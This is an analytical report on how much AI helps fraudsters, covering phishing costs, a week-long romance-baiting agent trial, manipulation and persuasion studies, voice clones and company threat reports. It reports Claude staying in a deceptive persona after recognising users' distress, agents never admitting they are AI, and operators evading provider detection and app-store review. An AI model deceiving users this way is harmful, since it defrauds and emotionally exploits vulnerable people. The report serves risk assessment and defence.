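Click rates alone are a poor guide to execution uplift because they don't reflect how many emails an attacker can afford. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 personalised emails, or $0.03 each. At a click rate of 10%, each click cost about $0.30.

Heiding and colleagues don't give a cost for the hand-written emails, but it can be estimated from the seven minutes each one took and an hourly wage. Their cost model uses two wages, $34.55, the US average, and $2.25, their figure for the global average.

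| Personalised emails | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click | Clicks for $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 | 333 |
| By hand at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | 24.2% | $1.08 | 92 |
| By hand at $34.55 an hour | $4.03 | 24.2% | $16.63 | 6 |

The AI's messages had a lower click rate than the human's but got more clicks per dollar, by a factor of about 55 at US wages and a little under four at the global average wage. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a scam compound with badly paid or captive workers. The graphics card needed about 50 hours to write to all 4,010 people, which would have taken one researcher about 468 hours by hand.

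Seven minutes is also fast for writing a phishing message by hand. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to match their tool's research and writing manually. At that pace, each click on a hand-written message would cost nearly five times as much, unless the extra care raised the click rate.

Clicks per dollar is also a flawed measure, because it favours the cheapest possible email, and a generic message costs almost nothing to write. If sending costs one cent, as Heiding and colleagues estimate, generic emails to people with public information would cost about $0.17 per click and automated personalised ones about $0.38. An attacker who can always find more addresses should then send generic emails, but one with a fixed list should personalise if the additional clicks are worth more than they cost. Among the 3,177 people whom Czybik and colleagues' automated emails reached,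 generic emails would have produced about 186 clicks instead of 330. Personalisation therefore added 144 clicks for about $100, or roughly $0.70 for each additional click.

Cost hardly matters to an attacker who wants one particular person's password. Heiding and colleagues note this exception, citing the 2016 phishing email that fooled John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An attacker would pay $4, or even $400, for a better chance that a target like Podesta clicks.

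The $0.30 also leaves out the cost of building the tool. Heiding and colleagues value the 260 hours an engineer spent on theirs at $16,120. Spread over the 330 clicks in the German trial, that would add about $49 per click. Automation therefore pays off when an attacker reuses the tool or gets it from someone else. Coding models have probably made such tools much cheaper to build since then.

### From clicks to money

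Both papers also make claims about attackers' returns. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. Their model multiplies the click rate by a conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in a payment) and by an industry estimate of $136 per victim, then subtracts the cost of the attacker's time. They had no conversion rates for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%.

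The model's least convincing input is the experts' time. It assumes 30 minutes for every expert email sent, although the experts wrote one email for all 24 people. If the half-hour covers the whole group, each email takes 75 seconds. At US wages and the median conversion rate, this changes the experts' result from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48, compared with $66 for the AI. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that a single email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is fair, but then there is also no reason to expect the email's 54% click rate to hold for that audience.

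The ratio of two profits is also unstable when one of them is close to zero. In the model, AI is about 36 times as profitable as the experts at the global average wage and the highest conversion rate, and about 80 times as profitable at the median rate. At US wages the experts always lose money, so the ratio is meaningless. The safer conclusion is that automation makes personalised phishing cheap enough to be profitable in many cases where writing each email by hand would not be.

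Czybik and colleagues write that automated spear phishing "clearly surpasses manual efforts in both effectiveness and efficiency". Their cost figures support the claim about efficiency. The claim about effectiveness is true only in comparison with generic emails, and their own result for hand-written personalised emails contradicts it. They also call the method lucrative, but they did not measure any earnings from it.

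People who click a phishing link do not always lose money. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation* notes that following a link is often not enough to compromise a computer, because modern security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed real phishing campaigns from the first email to the theft. At least 7.42% of the people who visited the fake pages entered their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. That is near the top of the range that Heiding and colleagues took from marketing, so their conversion rates may not be far off. Most visits, however, led to no fraud that the researchers could trace.

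Later defences can still stop a scam after the victim has been completely fooled. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Filters can catch phishing emails before anyone sees them, but the German trial deliberately bypassed them by having the university let its messages through. That may have made little difference, since the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tried it. AI may be a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of the phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues showed it and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. But they tested only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for any office.

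The value of a successful attack varies far more than click rates do. The average loss in the FBI's business email compromise complaints is nearly 900 times the $136 in the profit model. Oest and colleagues found that a small number of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. A trial that averages clicks over ordinary emails could therefore miss whether AI helps attackers find the rare campaign that works extremely well, which is much of what matters for losses. Heiding and Lermen suggest that an attacker can look for one by having a model write many versions, trying them on small groups and sending only the best to everyone else.

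## Testing long conversations, cloned voices and persuasion

A phishing test can end with one click, but a romance-baiting scam takes weeks of messages, most of which contain no request. Testing a single message therefore covers only the opening of the scam. It can't show whether a model remembers what the target said last week, or whether the target grows attached or suspicious.

A long conversation could work for or against the AI. If one message in a hundred contained a slip that gave the model away and made the target leave, only about 5% of conversations would last 300 messages. But a conversation also lets the model answer the target's doubts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for a political position in either a 200-word message or a chat, and the chat moved opinions 41% further. Those chats lasted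 nine minutes on average, so they don't show what happens over days.

### A week with an AI agent

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* combines a longer experiment with interviews. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers spoke to 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

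The 87% figure for scripted conversation comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. It is the share of staff who find targets and win their trust, so it includes some work besides chatting, such as setting up profiles. Other companies may divide their staff differently, so the 7.7-fold ceiling on output per worker is only a rough guide.

All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT every day. They mainly used it to translate messages, polish the tone and draft replies from the chat history. None described an operation in which AI handled all the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. They also said senior staff took over when it was time to extract the money.

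The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could build the trust. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would get to know two people on WhatsApp over seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was really an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept summaries of earlier days, waited before replying, made small typos and went offline at night. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

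The agent scored higher than the human partner on trust (p = 0.007), especially emotional trust. The volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and 46% of them installed its app, compared with 18% for the human partner.

These percentages come from only 22 people, because 10 of the 32 who started had withdrawn. They amount to about ten installations for the agent and four for the humans. Taken separately, the plausible range is 27% to 65% for the agent and 7% to 39% for the humans. The requests also differed. The agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have found one app more useful than the other.

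The human partners were a weak baseline too. They chatted as part of their jobs, whereas a scam worker has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The researchers note that their volunteers were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, so real targets may be easier to deceive. That is plausible, but it applies to both partners, so we still don't know which would do better with real victims.

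The trial is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could pass as human for a week with people who had no reason to doubt it. The agent forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself twice to another, but people accepted its excuses, so a slip is less likely to end a conversation than was assumed in the calculation above. It is weak evidence that the agent would outperform professional scammers, though a gang could profit from a cheap model that only matched them.

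After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers put this down to hindsight, but it may also mean that a warning beforehand would have helped the volunteers identify it.

### What the safety filters missed

AI companies have two obvious ways to stop a model from doing this work, and neither did well in the same study. The first is to make the model say that it is an AI. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one 100 times, in five different wordings, whether it was an AI, and none ever said that it was.

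The second is to filter the conversation. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. All of these flags were mistakes, such as taking friendly teasing for harassment, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero. Llama Guard caught 97.6% of their tax scam dialogues, which contain open threats. The other two tools caught none of the tax scam dialogues, because their makers designed them to detect abusive language, not fraud.

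The dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter that checks one message at a time would have had to flag friendly messages to catch them. Providers may still be able to detect these scams, because they can also look at a customer's whole account. Thousands of lonely singles writing from the same account would look odd even if each message was pleasant.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

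Another way to test a model is to count how often it uses manipulative tactics. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this propensity, and they measured it along with efficacy, which is how often people changed their minds or acted. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion on a public policy, or on which of two investment funds or two health supplements to choose. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of the chats, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative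 tactics. In the rest, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

Afterwards, people could act on their decision by using part of a small bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen fund or buy a trial of the supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios, and "switched sides" refers only to people who began on the opposite side.

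| Outcome | Chat, told to manipulate | Chat, given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Switched sides: policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched sides: investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched sides: supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Put up money: policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Put up money: investment | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Put up money: supplements | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In the policy chats, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did without those instructions. Yet about the same share of people switched sides in both cases. The two versions also had similar results on investments, but the manipulative version did clearly better on supplements. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

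The counts are also approximate, because another language model made them, and they cover only the policy chats. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. Perhaps they put people off, or perhaps the persuading model used them when someone was already resisting.

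For an assessor of fraud, the main gap in this design is that Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot with cards, while a gang would compare it with a person. They suggest that the model did so well on investments partly because a conversation helps people with technical details more than a card does, which is not manipulation. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not apply in another.

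*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, says the work provides a toolkit to measure manipulation "in the real world". A note in the same post gives a safer description, saying that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Google bases tests of its new models on this method, and its safety framework now includes a capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

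### AI against expert persuaders

Political persuasion trials do compare AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), persuaders used a text chat to try to move strangers' agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a chat about something neutral, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. In the trials with the debaters, AI averaged 13.9.

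The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain could be due to chance.

The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, whether or not the claims were true.

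This matters for fraud because an AI that poses as a person can't send 300 words in under a second. The agent in the romance-baiting trial wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and waited before sending them, so it didn't have the advantage that helped the AI beat the debaters. It probably won people over by being attentive and always available. A scammer's model would still be a strong persuader at human speed, since the slowed-down AI moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary people did.

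Earlier experiments with 76,977 people in Britain tested what else makes a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models and made a small one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

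Personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points, but in the German phishing trial, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. This is probably because personal details make the sender of a phishing email believable, while an argument about policy can persuade without them. An assessor therefore shouldn't use a result about personalisation in one kind of attack to predict its effect in another.

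Most of the persuasive effect fades. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In a follow-up to the debater trials 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading limits a scam much less than it limits an election campaign that reaches each voter once, because the scammer writes every day and needs the target's trust to last only until the payment.

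### Cloned voices

A voice clone has to convince a listener that a particular person is speaking. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who did not know that some were fake, and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The typical listener judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices.

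Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and tried to spot the fakes. They recognised 61% of the clones and correctly judged 67% of the genuine voices to be real. This test is more common, but the first test is closer to a scam call, because nobody warns the victim that the voice may be artificial.

Both tests used short clips, five seconds on average, of people the listeners didn't know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people usually know well how a partner or friend sounds, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. The results therefore apply more directly to an accounts clerk who hears a clone of a chief executive she has met twice than to a mother who hears a clone of her son.

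Listeners have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports a repeat of a 2021 test. Accuracy on fake audio barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine audio fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, meaning listeners mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes.

Software scored 94.5% in the same study, but it would still be hard to use on ordinary calls. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice and the software made errors equally often on real and fake voices, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

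Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) reported a more dramatic figure in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, which used actual scam scripts. Their 22 listeners heard 16 clips and correctly judged whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. This result deserves much less weight than those of the larger studies. The test used generic artificial voices instead of clones, and only two people recorded the human clips. They read out scripted hesitations, which may have made them sound less human.

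### How the design shapes the result

An assessor who plans a new trial has to decide what to ask of people, whom to recruit and what to measure.

More people will install a free app than send their savings to a stranger, so an experiment that makes a harmless request overstates how many would comply with a scammer. It doesn't necessarily overstate AI's advantage over a person. In one of the trials by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and AI raised it by 21.3p, a proportionally wider gap than the one for opinions. The stakes were still small, since people were giving away part of a pound they had just received. Experiments could also produce estimates that are too low because they leave out what attracts many victims. No ethics board would let researchers spend months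 giving people false hopes of love or a fortune.

**Paid volunteers or ordinary users.** Payment ensures that volunteers attend to arguments ordinary users might ignore. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

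The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, those shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Four in ten people in the eight-week group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

The gap was also wider because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade, and because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. The trial probably made hidden persuasion look weaker than it could be, since the researchers kept the chatbot restrained to avoid suspicion and participants knew they were in a study.

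The result is a serious objection to using survey trials to predict how far a chatbot could quietly sway its users. It applies less to fraud, because scammers raise the subject themselves. Someone who has spent two weeks writing to a supposed girlfriend is probably at least as attentive as a paid volunteer. Paid trials set the reply rate in the revenue formula at 100%, which is far too high, but they may still give a fair idea of whether AI is better than a person at persuading those who do reply.

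A scam succeeds only when someone acts, so measuring opinions, though easy, is not enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on another website. A short chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

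The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

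A test of opinions can therefore miss a model's ability to get willing people to act. That ability may matter more in an investment scam, where many targets already like the idea of making money. An opinion test can also identify the wrong version of a model as the most dangerous. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

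## Reading reports of AI-run fraud

Volunteers in a trial know they are in a study and lose nothing if a chatbot fools them, so for evidence about real victims, assessors rely heavily on threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. Companies write these reports partly to warn other platforms and partly to show that they police their own, so the facts needed to judge uplift are often scattered or missing.

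It helps to record every case on the same form, with six entries: what the model did, what people did, the scale, the money taken, what was possible before AI, and how the case came to light. If nobody has published an answer, the assessor should leave the entry blank. Otherwise assessors tend to use a large number of messages in place of a missing figure for the money taken.

### The dating-app network

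The Chinese studio that filled its dating apps with AI personas is a good case to start with because Anthropic gives more detail about it than companies usually do. Anthropic tracks the studio as GTG-15001.

| Entry | GTG-15001, two weeks in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the model did | Claude ran more than 4,700 personas without supervision and helped build the apps. Other companies' models edited portraits and suggested replies for human workers. |
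| What people did | Paid gig workers took live video calls, followed users on social media and chose among the suggested replies. There was about one real person to every three AI personas. |
| Scale | At least 25,000 users, about 2.36 million messages, more than 20 apps |
| Money taken | Blank. Users bought coins to keep matching and messaging. |
| What was possible before | Fake profiles run by staff or simple software |
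| How it came to light | Anthropic's own investigators found it. They mention no outside tip. |

The entry on what was possible before has to come from other sources. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against JDI Dating, an English company whose websites sent new members messages from invented profiles and made them buy a subscription to reply. The scheme is old, so any uplift must come from how widely and how convincingly the studio could run it.

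The volume is easier to grasp when converted into staff. Over 14 days, 2.36 million messages come to about 169,000 a day. If one worker can send 1,000 messages in a twelve-hour shift, or one every 43 seconds, the studio would have needed about 170 people at work every day to match Claude. That rate is an assumption. At 500 messages a shift, the studio would have needed about 340 workers, and at 2,000, about 85.

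*Four days to make victims fall in love*, an Associated Press investigation (Kinetz, 2026), provides some outside evidence to check this against. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, said in an interview that he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. Ten messages to each would make 1,000, so the assumption is plausible. But Koorimannil used software built on American companies' AI models. Someone without it would probably send fewer messages, which would push the estimate above 170.

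His case also shows why a count of targets is of little use on its own. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. At that pace, one captive worker with AI tools approached about as many people in two weeks as the whole dating-app network talked to. Most of his targets presumably never got far into a conversation, whereas the apps' users exchanged messages with personas, which sent each user up to 94 messages on average.

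### What the staff estimate leaves out

The figure of 170 workers describes the labour Claude did, which may be very different from the labour it saved. Anthropic has published nothing that shows whether the studio would otherwise have hired that many people or held fewer conversations.

The estimate also ignores the gig workers the studio paid per message, video call and follow. With three AI personas to each real person, 4,700 personas would imply nearly 1,600 of these workers. The true number could be much lower, because the ratio describes the profiles that users saw and one worker could appear in several apps. Still, a network that looks almost fully automated may have had more people working for it, at least part-time, than the model replaced.

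By far the biggest omission is revenue. The studio would have taken $12,500 in the two weeks if one user in a hundred spent $50 on coins, and $500,000 if one in five spent $100. I invented these figures, but both are consistent with everything Anthropic reports, so the operation could have been a minor nuisance or a lucrative business. Anthropic describes no attempt to steer users into false investments, which suggests that individual losses were much smaller than in romance-baiting scams, where people can lose their savings.

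The evidence on costs is better. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, ran AI romance scams in a simulated online environment and compared their cost with that of workers in a scam centre. Very small models could not run the scam on their own, but medium-sized open models could, and they cut the cost by more than 90%. If the invented gang whose staff cost $20 a conversation cut that cost by 90%, it would break even with one payer in 750 conversations instead of one in 75.

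If Francis and colleagues are right, cost no longer deters gangs from replacing workers with AI agents, as it did for the insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. But a simulation can't measure how many real people would pay, and a cheap agent that loses most of its victims could still earn less than an expensive worker.

### Why no single exchange looked like fraud

Many legitimate apps offer an AI companion and instruct the model to stay in character, and the studio's instructions to Claude were much like theirs. Its service was deceptive because it advertised the apps as fully human and charged people to talk to personas they believed were real people. Neither fact was visible inside a conversation. A reviewer who opened any one exchange would have seen a lonely person chatting with a friendly character, just as in an honest companion app.

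Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it carried on in persona anyway. Better context would not have fixed those cases, since Claude already had enough information to be concerned.

This kind of fraud also defeats safeguards that judge one request at a time, because they can't check whether the person receiving the messages knows that a machine is writing them. Stricter filtering of affectionate messages would restrict honest companion apps just as much.

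A model could admit to being an AI whenever a user sincerely asks, whatever its instructions say. This rule would work even if the model didn't detect the fraud. The studio told Claude never to disclose that it was an AI, and its software tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot, so the question evidently came up. An operator could still evade the rule by having software delete the admission before the user saw it, or by switching to an open-weight model without the rule. The rule would also require better models than those in the romance-baiting study, none of which ever admitted to being an AI.

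Checks on a customer's whole account should help more, but the studio had partly prepared for those too. It bought access through resellers in China and rotated throwaway accounts to spread out its traffic. Anthropic says it often catches accounts like these through its general detection of account abuse, so the way a customer gets access can reveal a fraud even when the content of the messages doesn't.

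Other companies had even less evidence. One provider's model edited portraits and another's suggested short replies, both ordinary tasks. Apple and Google reviewed the apps before listing them, but the studio had built an interface that appeared only during the review, and it could hide the page that sent payments to outside processors. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to the other AI companies and the two app stores, each of which would otherwise have seen only a harmless-looking part of the operation.

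This seems to conflict with another finding in *Cheap Date?*, that frontier models' safety features held up against romance scams. Both can be true, because the simulated scams may have been easier to recognise than a companion-app prompt, and the models in the study may be better at refusing than those the studio used in April. An assessor should probably rely on the simulation to judge whether a model will refuse a scam it can recognise, and on the dating-app case to judge whether a determined operator can hide the scam from the model.

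OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the same difficulty with simpler requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, which fall in a "gray zone" because they could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour across interactions instead of judging each one alone. This approach is close to unavoidable for fraud, because scammers often want only a translation from the model.

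### Three cases with different gaps

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram that sold AI help to romance scammers. It offered several models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Customers could ask the bot for a compliment to send to a target, for example, or a reply suited to a later stage of the scam. The model wrote the messages, while people did everything else, including finding the targets and collecting the money. The amount they took is again unknown.

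Anthropic calls the dating-app network a cousin of this case that operates at a much larger scale, but the figures for the two cases count different things. The bot's more than 10,000 monthly users were its customers, many of them presumably scammers, while the 25,000 people in the dating-app case were targets. If each customer used the bot on only three people, it reached more targets than the apps did in their two weeks. The apps were certainly more automated, but it isn't clear that they operated at a larger scale.

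The same report contains the strongest claim of uplift in any of these cases. North Korean workers take remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, and their salaries help fund the country's weapons programmes. The regime used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could place. Anthropic found operators who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude but still passed interviews and kept their jobs. If they were that dependent on Claude, it removed the need for the training that had limited their numbers.

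Claude mostly did ordinary work in this fraud. About 80% of the activity looked like that of people who already had the job, and only 10% was interview preparation. The employer got working code but was deceived about who wrote it. A test of how persuasively a model lies would miss nearly all of this uplift.

The evidence does not fully support the claim. Anthropic infers the workers' dependence from what they asked, but someone who asks for help with everything may be in a hurry rather than incompetent. The report also cites an FBI assessment that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure covers the whole scheme, including workers with proper training, so it isn't an estimate of what AI added. To estimate that, an investigator would need to know how many jobs the regime filled before and after its workers had access to a model.

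In fraud that uses deepfakes of company executives, the loss is often known but the details of the AI are sketchy. The best-documented case is that of Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message in the name of the chief financial officer about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

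Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters prepared the video in advance from public footage, and the fake colleagues gave orders without really conversing. So the criminals did not need a deepfake that could answer questions, which has been the hardest part to automate. The call appears to have overcome the employee's doubts, which is decent evidence that the fraud depended on the deepfake.

The Arup case is weaker evidence that deepfakes allow bigger thefts. In 2016 the Austrian aircraft-parts maker FACC disclosed that it had lost about €42 million, well above Arup's loss, to a fraud in which someone impersonated its chief executive by email, without any video. The Arup case does show that seeing and hearing a colleague is no longer a sufficient check on a suspicious email, though many companies would have treated it as one.

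### Old playbooks with AI added

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concluded that most of the scammers OpenAI had banned were using AI in existing schemes rather than inventing new ones. The cases it had seen by then support this. Early that year, OpenAI (2025) had described a romance-baiting network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments. By October, some gangs were more ambitious. One invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their trades, but the scammers had composed the whole discussion and translated it from Chinese in one block. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places.

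A judgement from October 2025 is old by the standards of this field, so it needs checking against what came later.

| Case | What the model did | What people did | Money taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Date Bait", February 2026 | Greeted targets as a flirtatious receptionist, then helped write and translate messages | Pressed targets to pay for a series of "tasks" | Perhaps thousands of dollars a day, unverified |
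| "False Witness", February 2026 | Translated chats and forged lawyers' credentials | Posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams | Perhaps thousands of dollars per victim, unverified |
| Poipet network, July 2026 | Wrote and translated chats and forged documents | Ran dating, investment, gambling and police scams | Total unknown |
| GTG-15001, September 2026 | Held most of the conversations | Handled video calls and other proofs of identity | Not reported |

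The first three fit OpenAI's description well. "Date Bait" is the most automated of them, but its chatbot mainly handled the opening. Human operators did more of the work on Telegram, and a "mentor" using ChatGPT pushed for the payments. Gangs in the romance-baiting study divided the work similarly.

The Poipet network, named after the Cambodian city where it probably operated, was still recruiting people to chat in 2026, which strongly suggests that AI had not replaced its staff. Its members used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. They also used it to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts, though OpenAI can't establish what happened to any individual.

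OpenAI's judgement still describes most known cases, but by 2026 there was at least one partial exception, GTG-15001. The studio's con was old, as the JDI Dating case shows, but it designed its business around a model that could hold thousands of conversations at once.

OpenAI's judgement is about whether the tricks are new. It doesn't cover how many more people they can now catch, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of low uplift. OpenAI also says that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI primarily for scaling and efficiency. When each conversation costs little, scaling leads to more victims. The North Korean scheme also used a familiar method, but according to Anthropic, it gained a workforce that could not have done the job before.

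The figures in the money column may be unreliable. OpenAI took the "Date Bait" figures from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify them. Staff who report to a demanding supervisor have reason to inflate their results. Currency conversions can also be wrong. One forged letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI gives as $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at early 2026 exchange rates.

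"False Witness" has firmer support than the others because the FBI and at least one of the law firms it impersonated had issued public warnings. Those warnings confirm that the scam existed and preyed on people who had already lost money, many of them elderly, but not how much it took from them.

### People who use AI to check for scams

Models also help potential victims. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, which it estimated was up to three times more often than people used it for scams. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had helped people correctly identify the scam in every scam operation the report described.

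This is a real benefit that any estimate of AI's net effect on fraud should include, but the ratio is a poor way to account for it. A person who checks a text message protects at most one potential victim, usually themselves, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands. People who ask are also already suspicious, and some would have avoided the scam without help. The victims who most need a second opinion may be those who have spent weeks falling in love with the scammer and see no reason to ask for one.

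The ratio also depends on how much scam activity OpenAI can recognise. If many scammers' requests look like ordinary translation, OpenAI undercounts them and the ratio looks better than it is. A more useful measure would be how often someone was about to pay and stopped after asking an AI. Banks could collect this data by asking customers who cancel a payment what changed their mind.

The two figures also imply a minimum number of scam uses. If people use ChatGPT to check for scams at least two million times a month, and no more than three or four times as often as others use it for scams, then it is used for scams at least half a million times a month. Most of those uses are presumably single messages, and one gang could account for thousands, but this is still far more activity than the published cases describe.

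### Which cases become public

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported just over 40 networks of scammers, hackers and influence operators, or about two a month. Published cases are therefore a tiny sample, and they were not selected at random.

Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That choice makes sense for a warning to other companies, which already know about routine uses such as translating messages. But a reader who treats the cases as representative will greatly overestimate how sophisticated the average scammer who uses AI is.

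Larger collections can have the same problem. For its analysis of hackers' techniques, Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts, which it chose from a larger number because they contained enough detail for a thorough assessment. Hackers who used Claude for one small task would leave less detail, so the study would leave them out more often. A similar study of fraud would probably miss many of the people who only wanted a translation.

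Which cases get reported also depends on who notices them. A tip from Meta led OpenAI (2025) to a gang that offered fake jobs and charged victims to access their earnings. WhatsApp supplied the lead on the Poipet network, an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot, and one Cambodian gang texted an OpenAI investigator. Scams on platforms that share information with AI companies are therefore more likely to be discovered than scams elsewhere.

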